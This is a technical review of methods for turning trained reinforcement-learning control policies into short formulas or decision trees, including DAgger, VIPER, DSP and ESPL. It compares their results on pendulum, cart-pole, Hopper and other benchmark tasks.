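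This couldn't happen if the agent's actions didn't affect its future inputs. Financial hedging comes close to that case. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) describes formulas fitted to an agent that decides how much of an asset to hold against an option. The inputs are the option's moneyness (how the asset's price compares with the price fixed in the contract), the time to maturity and the implied volatility. One trader's hedges presumably don't move any of these, so the formula receives the same states as the agent it copied. The fitted formulas often preserved the agent's performance and improved it on some measures, though not on all. The search may also have succeeded because it only had to find a correction to the Black-Scholes formula, a textbook rule that already hedges reasonably well.

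### Objective mismatch

Recording a wider range of states isn't always enough. Cyranka and colleagues took their pendulum states from the teacher's replay buffer, which stores data from the teacher's training. Such a buffer normally includes many clumsy early attempts, so it should cover the lower half of the circle much better than a good teacher's episodes do. The formula they fitted still averaged only −1,061.

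Two copies with the same squared error can also perform very differently. In the one-number system, a third controller, $u = -0.15x$, differs from the teacher by $0.03x$, as much as the bad copy does but in the other direction, so its squared error is the same in every state. Yet it gives $x' = 0.95x$ and brings $x$ to zero faster than the teacher does. If the reward at each step is $-x^2$, the return over 200 steps is −25 for the teacher, −2,613 for the bad copy and −10 for the third controller. Fitting by squared error cannot distinguish the two copies, even with perfect coverage of the states.

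*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) compares simple copies of several networks trained to play Atari games. A logistic-regression copy of the MsPacman agent had a fidelity of 82.9 percent but scored poorly. In RoadRunner, a decision tree had a fidelity of only 54.7 percent but slightly outscored the network it copied.

One can write down exactly how much each disagreement costs. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, uses an identity for this in tasks with a finite number of states and actions. In the notation used here, the discounted return that a copy $f$ loses against a teacher $\pi_T$ is

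$$\text{return}(\pi_T) - \text{return}(f) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_T(s)\,A_f(s, \pi_T(s))$$

Here $d_T(s)$ is the share of time the teacher spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The *advantage* $A_f(s, \pi_T(s))$ is how much the return would improve if the teacher chose one action, in state $s$, and the copy chose all the later ones. An ordinary fit does not take the advantage into account, which is zero where the two agree but may be large, tiny or negative where they disagree.

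A cruder bound assumes that every disagreement loses as much reward as possible. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the copy disagrees 1 percent of the time, that bound allows a loss of 200. No two policies can differ by more than that, so the bound is uninformative. On a task with a key, a door and 16,944 reachable states, Garrido-Merchán computed a bound from the advantages instead, and it was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700. A typical disagreement there reduced reward far less than the worst case would. The method requires a complete list of the states, so it can't be used on a pendulum, which has infinitely many.

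### DAgger: let the copy act and ask the teacher

The standard repair for distribution shift is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

On the pendulum, the first round is the ordinary fit to 10,000 states from 50 of the teacher's episodes. In the second round, the formula controls the pendulum for another 50 episodes, and the teacher computes the torque it would have applied in each state the formula reaches. These 10,000 new examples join the old ones, and the search fits a new formula to all 20,000. The third round runs that new formula, and so on. The final choice is the formula that did best in validation, which isn't necessarily the last.

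If the first formula leaves the rod circling at the bottom, the second round produces thousands of examples of what the teacher would do there. In the one-number system, the weak copy drifts to 7.3, where it applies −0.66 and the teacher would apply −0.88. That one state now contributes more to the squared error than all of the teacher's original states combined, so the next fit has to match the teacher there.

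Ross and colleagues also let the teacher take some of the actions during the early rounds, because early copies make many mistakes and can visit states that no longer matter once the copy improves. This matters more for a short formula than for a large model, because a formula with a handful of terms has little capacity to spare for irrelevant states. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, though, the simplest version, in which the teacher acts only in the first round, often worked best.

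The theory explains why the repair matters more in long tasks. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, an episode has $T$ steps, and the copy picks a wrong action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the teacher's states. For plain imitation, Ross and colleagues give the bound

$$\text{cost}(f) \le \text{cost}(\pi_T) + T^2\epsilon$$

There are $T$ chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps, because the copy may never get back to states it knows. The square is not an artefact of a loose proof, since there are tasks in which the extra cost really does grow that way. With 200 steps and one wrong action per thousand, the bound allows 40 points of extra cost out of a possible 200. For DAgger, after enough rounds, the bound on the best copy becomes

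$$\text{cost}(f) \le \text{cost}(\pi_T) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy over the states from all $N$ rounds, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. If the teacher can recover from any mistake at a cost of 2, then with the same error rate the term that grows with $T$ is 0.4 instead of 40.

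DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over to formulas. If a wrong push drops the pole and ends the episode, not even the teacher can recover, so $u$ grows with $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, for which the learner can reliably find a near-best fit in each round. A search over expression trees isn't guaranteed to find one. For continuous actions, it is also unclear what counts as wrong, since a formula's torque almost never equals the teacher's exactly. DAgger is still a sensible way to fit formulas.

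The method suits neural-network teachers well because a network can label 10,000 states almost instantly. Labelling thousands of states is tedious for a person, such as the human driver Ross and colleagues used as the expert in one of their tests, a racing game. With a network as the teacher, most of the computation goes into the symbolic regression, which has to run again in every round.

How much DAgger helps depends on the task and on what the copy can express. Garrido-Merchán compared it with one-pass copying for policies written as ordered lists of if-then rules. DAgger helped on cart-pole but made almost no difference on Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing upward. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, its better data helped little until the rules were detailed enough to use it. The rules trained with DAgger scored −201 when they divided each input coarsely and up to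 155 with finer divisions, against the teacher's 221. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, adapted DAgger to a four-legged robot, a much larger problem that a later section discusses.

### VIPER: weight states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger changes which states are in the data, but by default it still counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a task in which this picks the wrong policy. Counting disagreements favours a copy that always goes left, because it agrees with the teacher in nearly every state it visits, even though it earns nothing. A copy that always goes right scores less than one point below the teacher, but is rejected because it disagrees with the teacher in a large share of the states it visits.

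Their algorithm, VIPER, runs DAgger but gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

$V(s)$ is the return the teacher expects from the state. $Q(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ once and the teacher then takes over. The weight is therefore the expected return lost by taking the worst action once. Suppose a cart-pole episode has 400 steps left. If the pole is upright and still, the teacher can recover from either push, so both lead to about 400 points and the weight is close to zero. If the pole is falling and about to pass the 12-degree limit, the right push may still lead to 400 points while the wrong one leads to 2, so the weight is 398. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the copy learns mostly from states where a mistake would greatly reduce the return.

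Some training algorithms already produce $Q$. For teachers that give only action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues replace $Q$ with the logarithm of each action's probability. This gives more weight to states where the teacher is more confident. It is a rough substitute, because a network can be highly confident about a choice that hardly matters.

The copies were decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. The main comparison was on Atari Pong, with seven numbers describing the ball and paddle in place of the screen image. Both methods produced trees that matched the network's perfect score of 21, but VIPER's had 769 nodes and DAgger's had 7,967. For a score of 20, the trees had 127 and 3,459 nodes, respectively. Bastani and colleagues think the likely reason is VIPER's accuracy in critical states. The results fit that explanation, but they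 made this comparison on only one game. On cart-pole, a tree with a single test earned the maximum score.

On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 and the network it imitated scored 4,189. The tree achieved 96 percent of the network's return through imitation alone, but it has 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because software can check them, and size matters less for that purpose.

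A tree can score perfectly in tests and still fail from some starting positions. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree earned the maximum score in all 50 test games. A solver then found a starting position near one side of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. Because the copy was a tree, Bastani and colleagues could find the bad decision and override it by adding one question at the top. The solver then proved that the corrected tree never loses.

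The weights can be used with models other than trees. A formula search, for example, can multiply each squared error by $w(s)$ before averaging, much as Kubalík and colleagues gave extra weight to errors at their robot arm's target. When actions are continuous, one has to either try a range of values to find the worst action or replace it with a smaller deviation that the formula might plausibly make.

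### GM-DAGGER and SPID

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) combine data aggregation with formulas in *Symbolic Policy Distillation for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They criticize earlier work for concentrating on keeping the return and paying too little attention to fidelity.

Li and colleagues' aggregation method, GM-DAGGER, replaces the usual average loss with a geometric mean. A geometric mean multiplies its terms and takes a root, so it responds to proportional changes. Halving a term from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers it as much as halving another from 1 to 0.5, whereas the smaller improvement would barely change an ordinary average. The full framework, SPID, then uses symbolic regression to turn the network into equations. They tested SPID in six environments with teachers from five training algorithms and report that it preserved both return and fidelity better than the alternatives.

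This is the most direct evidence that aggregation works for formulas as well as for trees, but it comes from a workshop paper, so some caution is reasonable until others reproduce it. The geometric mean may also favor a formula that is nearly exact in many easy states but has a large error in a critical one, whereas VIPER's weights emphasize the critical states.

### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

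DAgger and VIPER both have to run the copy and query the teacher again, so neither can be used when only old recordings are available. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) proposes EXPLAIN, a method for that case.

The recordings contain the teacher's states and, for each one, the estimated value of every possible action. The copy is a linear policy. It computes one weighted sum of the inputs per action and converts the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to increase

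$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_T(s, a)\bigr] - \eta \sum_{s,a} \bigl(\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \pi_T(a \mid s)\bigr)^2$$

The advantage term takes states from the recordings and actions from the copy, so it rewards actions that are good by the teacher's own estimates. The other term is ordinary imitation, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two.

Their first experiment shows when the advantage term helps. In a pole-balancing task, they replaced the continuous force with 100 numbered actions whose forces followed a sine wave, so almost every force appeared about four times. Imitation penalises the copy for choosing action 12 when the teacher chose action 62, even though both push the cart in the same direction with almost the same force and therefore have almost the same advantage. With three, five or ten recorded trajectories, imitation alone came close to the teacher, and adding the advantage term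 gave a higher average with less variation between runs. On MountainCar with 50 actions, imitation alone was sufficient, which Dispoto and colleagues attribute to the task tolerating small errors.

They also copied a trading agent whose decisions came from boosted trees. The linear copy made a profit they consider satisfactory compared with the original's, and its weights revealed a simple rule: buy when more units are wanted than offered at the best price, and sell in the opposite case. The simulation had no transaction costs, so it doesn't show whether the rule would make money in a real market.

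Dispoto and colleagues derive the two terms from a bound on how much return the copy can lose, but the bound gives little guidance on how to balance them. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would multiply the imitation term by 495,000. In the pole and car experiments, they set $\eta$ to 0.01 and 0.001. The method also doesn't address distribution shift, because every training state still comes from the teacher. It currently handles only discrete actions. A linear policy also can't express the product of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ that the good pendulum formulas depend on, unless it is given that product as an input.

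### Tuning the constants on reward

A more direct repair is to stop imitating once the search has found a form, and then adjust the constants to raise the return. Cyranka and colleagues did this with the pendulum formula that scored −1,061.

They tried two ways of tuning the constants. The first was CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws many sets of constants from a bell-shaped distribution, runs each set in the simulator, and shifts and stretches the distribution towards the sets that scored best. It needs only the returns. The second was to write the simulator in PyTorch, calculate how the return of a whole episode changes with each constant, and use that gradient to adjust the constants to increase the return.

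| Pendulum controller | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Formula after regression only | −1,061 | |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | 183 |
| Formula tuned by CMA-ES | −165 | 113 |
| Original network | −149 | 86 |

Each average after tuning comes from 100 episodes. Scores vary enough between episodes that the 16-point gap between the CMA-ES formula and the network is only about one standard error, so the two may be equally good on average. The gradient-tuned formula is clearly worse than the network.

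The CMA-ES formula simplifies to

$$a = -(8.39\sin\theta + 2.09\,\omega)\cos\theta + 0.24\sin\theta$$

Guo and colleagues learned a very similar formula without a teacher, with main terms $-8.11\cos\theta\sin\theta - 1.79\,\omega\cos\theta$. So regression on the network's actions found essentially the right form, but its wrong constants lowered the return by nearly 900 points.

Tuning closed less of the gap on cart-pole swing-up, a harder task. A longer formula scored 334 after CMA-ES, compared with 383 for the network. The formula's structure may have been inadequate, or CMA-ES may have missed better constants.

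Tuning on reward addresses both problems, because the formula runs on the states it reaches and is scored by its return. But the tuned formula may no longer closely match the teacher. In the one-number system, with a reward of $-x^2$, tuning would move the constant from −0.09, past the teacher's −0.12, to −1.1, which sends $x$ to zero in one step. That is the best controller under this reward, but it applies about nine times the teacher's force. The average return can also hide serious faults that remain after tuning, which the section on stability and robustness covers.

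Rules can be improved by editing them, much as formulas can be improved by tuning their constants. Garrido-Merchán edits the extracted rule list and keeps a change only if it raises the exact return. On the key-and-door task, this reached the best possible return in all fifteen runs. When he stopped the teacher's training early, the edited rules outperformed the teacher in all fifteen runs, so a teacher's mistakes need not limit the copy if the reward is available to correct them.

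### Is regression fundamentally flawed?

The regression baseline in the first table was the simplest version of the method. It fitted formulas to data recorded in advance, without then adding states that the formulas reached or tuning their constants on reward. Its scores are fair evidence against fitting a formula once and deploying it, but they don't show that regression would fail with these repairs.

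On the narrower claim, the baseline has held up well. Cyranka and colleagues got −1,061 on the pendulum from regression alone, not far from the −1,207 of Landajuela and colleagues, and they say that earlier work had found the same weakness. The best counterexample predates both papers and comes from Kubalík and colleagues, whose 2017 robot-arm formulas matched their teacher's return without aggregation or automatic tuning on reward. But their samples did not come from the teacher's own trajectories, and they weighted the errors and picked the final formulas by hand. The arm also has just two inputs, so covering every region is easy.

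Copying a network's actions seems to be a workable approach, despite the broader claim that it isn't. The tuned pendulum formula shows that regression can find a good form even when its constants are useless, and VIPER shows that imitation with well-chosen states and weights can match a network exactly on Pong. If the results of Li and colleagues hold up, formulas benefit from aggregation too.

Much of this evidence comes from tasks easier than the hardest ones in the table. The pendulum and cart-pole have one action dimension. VIPER's half-cheetah task is closer to Hopper in difficulty, but it needed a tree of nearly ten thousand nodes, so the result supports imitation but not the use of short formulas. A fairer test would repeat the 2021 fits for Hopper and BipedalWalker with aggregated data, weighted states and tuned constants, under the same length limit. I would guess that the scores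 would improve greatly on 47 and −111 but still fall short of the networks' scores, since tuning still left a gap on cart-pole swing-up.

Some researchers favour skipping imitation. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, argue that converting a trained policy into a tree loses information, and that optimising the tree directly is better. Landajuela and colleagues had already taken a similar view of formulas, and judged each candidate by the return it achieved.

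## Searching for a formula by reward

A search can also score a formula by running it. For the pendulum, the formula controls the rod for a few episodes, and its score is its average return. Like tuning the constants on reward, this avoids distribution shift and objective mismatch, and it makes the teacher optional.

Scoring this way is much slower than checking a formula against a table of recorded states. Ten pendulum episodes take 2,000 simulator steps, and the steps within each episode must run in order. The scores are also noisy. The pendulum network that Cyranka and colleagues copied had a standard deviation of 86 points between episodes. With a similar spread, an average over ten episodes has a standard error of about 27 points. If a search tested 1,000 equally good formulas, the top-scoring 5 percent would score about 56 points above their true average by luck. The winner therefore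 needs a second test on fresh episodes. Starting every candidate from the same states also removes much of the luck.

### Deep symbolic policy

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* introduced deep symbolic policy (DSP) in 2021. Like the method of Petersen and colleagues, DSP generates formulas with a recurrent network, but it trains the network on the formulas' returns rather than on their fitting errors. In each round, the network generates a batch of formulas, each formula controls the system for some episodes, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make formulas like the best ones more likely.

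As in regression, the generator can enforce rules while it writes a formula. To keep a formula within ten tokens, for example, the algorithm adds the number of tokens written so far to the number of branches that still need one. When the total reaches ten, it blocks every operator, so only inputs and constants can fill the remaining places. Blocking tokens can also rule out formulas with no inputs, which would apply the same torque at every step.

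The update is the same risk-seeking policy gradient. Let $p_\theta(f)$ be the probability that a generator with parameters $\theta$ writes formula $f$, let $R(f)$ be the formula's average return, and let $R_q$ be the return that only the best fraction $q$ of formulas reach. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,(R(f) - R_q)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(f)\;\big|\;R(f) \ge R_q\,\bigr]$$

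Formulas above the threshold become more likely, in proportion to how far they exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Symbolic Regression for Load Modeling* (2025), which later used this gradient, points out that $R_q$ is usually impossible to calculate exactly, so the algorithm estimates it from the current batch.

An example shows why this suits the search for a controller. Suppose half the pendulum formulas in a batch begin with one token and always score −400. The other half begin with a second token, and 95 percent of them score −1,200 while 5 percent score −155. A gradient that raises the average return makes the first token more likely, because formulas that begin with the second average −1,148. With $q = 0.05$, the threshold is −400. Formulas that score −400 get a weight of zero and those that score −155 get a weight of 245, so the generator learns to begin more formulas with the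 second token.

The generator can also settle too early on one kind of formula. It chooses the root of each formula's tree first, so if a few formulas that begin with a sine happen to score well, it may soon produce only formulas that begin with a sine. Landajuela and colleagues added two measures to counter this. One builds on entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the token probabilities spread out, and the other changes the generator's initial probabilities.

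DSP tunes the constants after this search. Fitting them for every candidate, as in regression, would take many episodes here, because each new set of constants has to be tested on more of them. According to Guo and colleagues, DSP used several methods for this step, including Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the return depends on the constants and uses it to choose the next set to try.

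### Replacing a network one action at a time

Hopper needs three torques at every step, and a search for three formulas at once rarely gets a useful score. If the formula for the knee is bad, the figure falls over even if the formula for the hip is good. DSP's solution, called anchoring, uses a trained network for the actions that do not yet have a formula.

In the first stage on Hopper, each candidate formula supplies one torque and the network supplies the other two. The search keeps the best formula, which supplies that torque in the second stage while new candidates supply another and the network supplies the third. In the third stage, candidates supply the remaining torque, so the network is no longer used. For a task with only one action, the search doesn't need the network.

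During the search, the network controls the actions that don't have formulas yet. The formula doesn't have to match the torque that the network would have applied. One drawback is that the network can compensate for a mediocre formula in the early stages, for example by correcting a lean that the formula causes, but it can't do so in the last stage, when formulas control every action. Later formulas can adapt to earlier ones, but the form of an earlier formula is fixed. Guo and colleagues also suspect that dependence on the network may limit the final return. The section on how searches grow covers the computation needed to repeat the search for each action.

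### Adjusting the formula by gradient

ESPL (Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning), introduced by Guo and colleagues in 2023, removed both the generator and the network partner. It calculates which way to change each constant, whereas DSP gives the generator one number for each formula it tries.

The search starts with a large network whose units are the operators of a formula. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes them to units that multiply, divide, or take a sine, cosine, exponential or logarithm. A very small network of this kind can express the pendulum formula from the beginning of the report, using two weighted sums of the three inputs and one unit that multiplies the sums. If the sums are $4.27\cos\theta + 0.62$ and $1.9\sin\theta + 0.42\,\omega$, and the last layer reverses the sign, the output is exactly that policy. Three of the six weights on the inputs are zero.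 The full network can express a vast number of formulas, and training has to find the constants and switch off most of the connections.

A mask does the switching. Each weight $w_i$ has a probability $p_i$ of staying in the formula. The algorithm draws a 1 with that probability and otherwise a 0, and multiplies the weight by the result. The expected number of surviving connections is the sum of the probabilities, so the training loss includes

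$$L_{\text{select}} = \max\Bigl(\sum_i p_i - \ell,\; 0\Bigr)$$

where the target $\ell$ falls during training from the full number of connections to a small one. A random draw has no slope that could tell the algorithm how to change $p_i$. ESPL therefore rounds a smooth function of $p_i$ and some random noise to 0 or 1, and uses the slope of the smooth function for the update.

A simpler way to remove connections is to penalise the absolute size of the weights, as LASSO does. But this also shrinks the weights that should stay, and a good controller may need large ones. When Guo and colleagues tried it, the return fell from 2,442 to 1,546 on Hopper and from 309 to 7 on BipedalWalker.

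ESPL uses protected versions of division and the logarithm, each with a small positive bound. If a denominator falls below its bound, the division returns 0, and a penalty equal to the shortfall pushes the denominator back up. The logarithm has a similar rule but returns the logarithm of its bound. Anyone who copies a printed formula also needs these rules. In one of ESPL's formulas for BipedalWalker, a fraction has the denominator $3.26\,s_{23} - 1.45$, where $s_{23}$ is a range reading of the terrain. When that reading is below about 0.44, the denominator is negative, so the trained policy uses 0 for the whole fraction, while the fraction as printed gives a different number.

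The training algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for neural-network policies. A separate network, the critic, learns to estimate the return of any action in any state. Its estimates show whether slightly more torque would help, and calculus gives the effect of each constant on the torque. The algorithm combines the two to adjust the constants, so it needs no gradients from the simulator. SAC also stores every step and learns from it repeatedly. A second small network sets how much random variation to add to the actions for exploration. Neither network is needed after training.

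ESPL's success depends partly on the layout of its operator network. In the version Guo and colleagues adopted, each layer also receives the state and the outputs of all earlier layers, and the early layers contain more multiplication and division. The walker scored −12 with a plain layout that lacked the extra connections, and 299 with the connections but no special arrangement of operators. On the pendulum, the layout with only the extra connections scored −144, better than the adopted version's −152.

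### Scores on eight tasks

ESPL and DSP use the same eight benchmark tasks. Besides those already described, the tasks include balancing two poles joined end to end on a cart and swinging up a pole attached to a cart. Guo and colleagues averaged returns over 1,000 episodes and took DSP's scores from the 2021 paper.

| Task | Action dimensions | DSP | ESPL | Seven network algorithms, lowest to highest |
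|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 for all |
| MountainCar | 1 | 99.1 | 94.0 | 93.6 to 95.4 |
| Pendulum | 1 | −155.4 | −151.7 | −201.6 to −145.5 |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 1 | 9,150 | 9,360 | 9,188 to 9,360 |
| Pendulum swing-up on a cart | 1 | 891.9 | 890.4 | 254.7 to 892.9 |
| LunarLander | 2 | 261.4 | 283.6 | 238.5 to 276.9 |
| Hopper | 3 | 2,122 | 2,442 | 1,679 to 2,744 |
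| BipedalWalker | 4 | 311.8 | 309.4 | 209.4 to 314.2 |

Landajuela and colleagues reported that their formulas beat all seven algorithms, both in average rank and in average normalised return. The comparison above contradicts the claim about rank. DSP comes fourth of eight when ranked against the seven algorithms alone, behind TD3, SAC and TRPO. When ESPL and the regression baseline are included, TD3 and SAC still lead, ESPL is third and DSP is fifth. The ranking probably changed because Guo and colleagues ran each network algorithm three times and kept the best run.

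Ranks are a poor summary of these results. DSP comes last of the eight methods on the double pendulum, but its score is only about 2 percent below the best. It also has no result as bad as the 254.7 that A2C, a network algorithm, scored on the swing-up task. The table supports the more modest claim that short formulas found by reward can match networks on these tasks. Hopper is the clearest exception, since ESPL's score of 2,442 is 15 percent above DSP's but below those of five of the seven networks. On BipedalWalker the two formula methods are practically tied.

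DSP had more attempts at the harder tasks than ESPL and the networks, which had three runs per task. It made three training runs per action dimension and kept the best policy, so it had nine runs for Hopper and twelve for BipedalWalker. Picking the best of three runs raises the expected score by about 0.85 standard deviations over a single run, and picking the best of nine raises it by about 1.5. A typical single run would therefore score lower than the reported results.

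ESPL's higher returns come with longer formulas. Guo and colleagues, who average length over action dimensions, report a mean of about 13 for ESPL and about 8 for DSP, and call ESPL's formulas slightly longer. On Hopper, ESPL's formulas are twice as long as DSP's.

The saving in simulation is much larger. On each of the five tasks with one action, DSP used two million episodes and ESPL used 500. For the pendulum, that is 231 days of simulated time compared with 83 minutes. Guo and colleagues describe the saving as a factor of thousands, which is right for those five tasks. On the other three, DSP needed 400,000 episodes and ESPL between 1,000 and 3,000, a factor of 133 to 400. DSP's totals leave out the episodes it spent on tuning constants, so the true gap is wider. But an episode in which Hopper falls at once counts as much as one that lasts 1,000 steps. ESPL also does more calculation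 per step, because it trains a critic and reuses old data.

Because their method needs so few episodes per task, Guo and colleagues could also apply it to a family of related tasks, which would have been impractical with DSP. A network takes a few trial episodes from a new cart-pole as input and outputs the constants and the mask for a formula. The resulting policy uses the pole's angle and angular velocity, like the earlier cart-pole formula. Both coefficients tend to rise when the motor is weaker or the pole is longer, as expected.

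### Searching inside a learned model

Both methods need a simulator or a machine that can safely run bad policies. The owner of a gas turbine may have only recordings of normal operation. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) addressed that case four years before DSP.

They first trained small neural networks to predict how each state variable changes after an action. Together, these networks form a *world model*, a learned substitute for the simulator. Genetic programming then evolved policy formulas, scoring each by its discounted return in the world model from a fixed set of starting states. For cart-pole, they trained the networks on 10,000 transitions under random pushes, just over four minutes of movement. The search tested 1,000 formulas in each of 1,000 generations, running each formula for 100 steps from each of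 1,000 starting states. That comes to about 100 billion steps, all in the world model.

Their measure of complexity reflects what an engineer might find readable. An input, a constant or an addition counts as one, a division as two, a hyperbolic tangent as four and an if-statement as five. The neural-network policy they compared against on cart-pole has a complexity of 2,471.

On the mountain car, a formula of complexity 1 that applies force in the direction the car is moving was enough to reach the top of the hill. Formulas of complexity 5 or more had a median penalty of 41.8 in the world model, compared with 41.0 for the network. This is a difference of roughly two steps in a drive of about 65. On cart-pole, formulas of complexity 13 or more had a median penalty of at most 27.5, close to the network's 27.1.

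On the true cart-pole dynamics, however, the median formula of complexity 11 or more did better than the network. Hein and colleagues infer that the network had learned to exploit errors in the world model, which a short formula had too little freedom to do. This explanation is plausible and suggests that formulas have an advantage unrelated to readability, but the evidence comes from one network policy and one task.

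The study also compared this search with regression on the network's actions. On the mountain car, regression did almost as well. On cart-pole, it was worse at almost every complexity and varied more between runs, even with a population ten times as large. This is independent evidence that one-pass fitting is weak, though again it was tested without the repairs described in the previous section. Hein and colleagues report the same advantage for the search on an industrial benchmark with three actions, delayed effects and a state they had to approximate with 180 numbers.

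### Writing the value function as a formula

The value functions that Kubalík and colleagues evolved in 2019 use the reward in a different way. The search looks for a formula $V$ that satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \bigl[\,r(s, a) + \gamma\,V(s')\,\bigr]$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows when the agent applies $a$ in $s$. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads.

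For a pendulum on a motor, Kubalík and colleagues took 961 states and 11 voltages and calculated all 10,571 next states and rewards in advance. Their most reliable method on the simplest test, *symbolic value iteration*, starts with $V = 0$ everywhere. This makes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation the best immediate reward in each state, and symbolic regression fits a formula to those numbers. The method puts that formula into the right-hand side, which now covers rewards over two steps, and fits a new formula to the result. After 50 rounds, it keeps whichever intermediate formula controls the system best. A variant called *symbolic policy iteration* uses the previous formula to find the best action in each state, then holds those actions fixed while fitting the next formula. The researchers also tried to evolve a formula that satisfies the equation directly, but this mostly failed.

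A small error in the equation did not reliably predict good control. In a test where a motor had to reach a set speed despite friction, direct search achieved a typical error of 0.30, but only 11 of its 30 runs found a formula that worked from every starting point. Value iteration had a larger error, 2.57, but succeeded in all 30 runs. This is another case of objective mismatch, since a controller only needs the formula to rank the candidate actions correctly.

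On the pendulum, value iteration found a fully successful formula in 28 or 29 of 30 runs, depending on the regression program, and one such formula also worked on a physical pendulum. With two links and two motors, the best combination succeeded fully in only 5 of 30 runs, and a run took about 24 hours. But a conventional value function stored on a grid did worse, controlling the two links from only 3 of 13 starting positions.

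The result is a formula for the value function, not for the policy. The controller still has to try all 11 voltages in a model of the system at every step, so it needs that model for as long as it runs. The published example for the pendulum has 100 constants, far fewer than the 122,101 parameters of the deep network Kubalík and colleagues compare it with, but few people would learn much from reading it.

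### Fitting formulas while the network trains

*S-REINFORCE* (Dutta, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines imitation and reward. It builds on REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that runs an episode and then makes each action more likely in proportion to the rewards that followed it. Every ten episodes from episode 400 onwards, genetic programming fits formulas to the network's action probabilities, using data from the latest episode.

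The formulas then choose the actions in every tenth training episode between 500 and 1,800, and the network learns from the outcomes. Because the network might have chosen differently, the algorithm weights each step by the network's probability of taking that action divided by the formula's. If the network would push right with probability 0.6 and the formula with probability 0.8, a push to the right gets a weight of 0.75. This correction, called importance sampling, keeps the formula's choices from biasing the network.

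Averaged over five runs, the method scored 198 on a version of cart-pole with a maximum score of 200, and plain REINFORCE scored 189. *Interpretable Policy Extraction with Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter account by Dutta, Wang and colleagues, gives 196 and 184. On Acrobot the scores were −110 and −162, but results varied so much between runs that the gap could be chance. On LunarLander they were −275 and −295, and both methods failed by comparison with ESPL's formula, which scored 284.

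The LunarLander formula fails because it can't steer the craft in flight. Its average command for the side engines is $0.95\,s_4 s_5 s_7 / s_1$, where $s_7$ is 1 if one of the legs touches the ground and 0 otherwise, so the command is zero until landing. Dutta and colleagues list scores only for the training agent as a whole, not for the formulas acting alone, so it isn't clear how well even the cart-pole formula controls the cart by itself.

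The methods differ mainly in what they require.

| Method | Where the score comes from | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DSP | Episodes in a simulator | A trained network if there are several actions |
| ESPL | A critic trained on episodes in a simulator | Operators with usable gradients |
| Genetic programming in a learned model | Imagined episodes in the model | Recordings with varied actions |
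| Symbolic value functions | Rewards calculated from a model of the system | The same model during control |
| S-REINFORCE | Fit to the network's probabilities | A network in training and a simulator |

### Work since 2025

Newer work mostly still scores candidates by return but searches for different kinds of policy. *BASIL* (2025) evolves short lists of if-then rules without gradients or a pretrained network. Its policy for Acrobot has three rules with seven conditions and averaged −75 in a typical run, meaning it raised the arm in about 75 steps. That is better than S-REINFORCE's −110, although the S-REINFORCE figure is an average over five runs.

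*Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026) evolves agents that compute each action with a separate small program. It reports that earlier genetic programming matched or beat deep reinforcement learning on tasks with up to three actions but did worse on tasks with more. ESPL's result on BipedalWalker, which has four actions, suggests that this limit depends on the search method.

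*Code to Control* (2026) uses a language model to write controllers with adjustable parameters for ten simulated robots. These controllers scored higher than two earlier program-writing methods on nine of the ten, with 6 calls to the language model per task instead of 30. Returns can mislead on Hopper and three similar tasks, according to the paper, because the robot earns points just for staying upright. In Gymnasium's Hopper, a policy that stood still for all 1,000 steps would collect about 1,000 points. A search by reward could easily select such a policy, and the problem would show up only in the distance travelled.

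*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) searches for programs by their performance in 14 games, without a teacher network to imitate. It argues that imitation can succeed only if the programming language is rich enough to mimic the network, while a search by reward needs only a program that performs well, which may be much simpler.

### Why the formula may not resemble any network

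That freedom is a drawback for anyone who wants to understand a particular network. The clearest example is MountainCar, where DSP's formula scored 99.1 and the best of the seven networks scored 95.4. A policy that acted exactly like one of those networks would have the same average return, so the formula, though it may be the better controller, does not describe any of them exactly.

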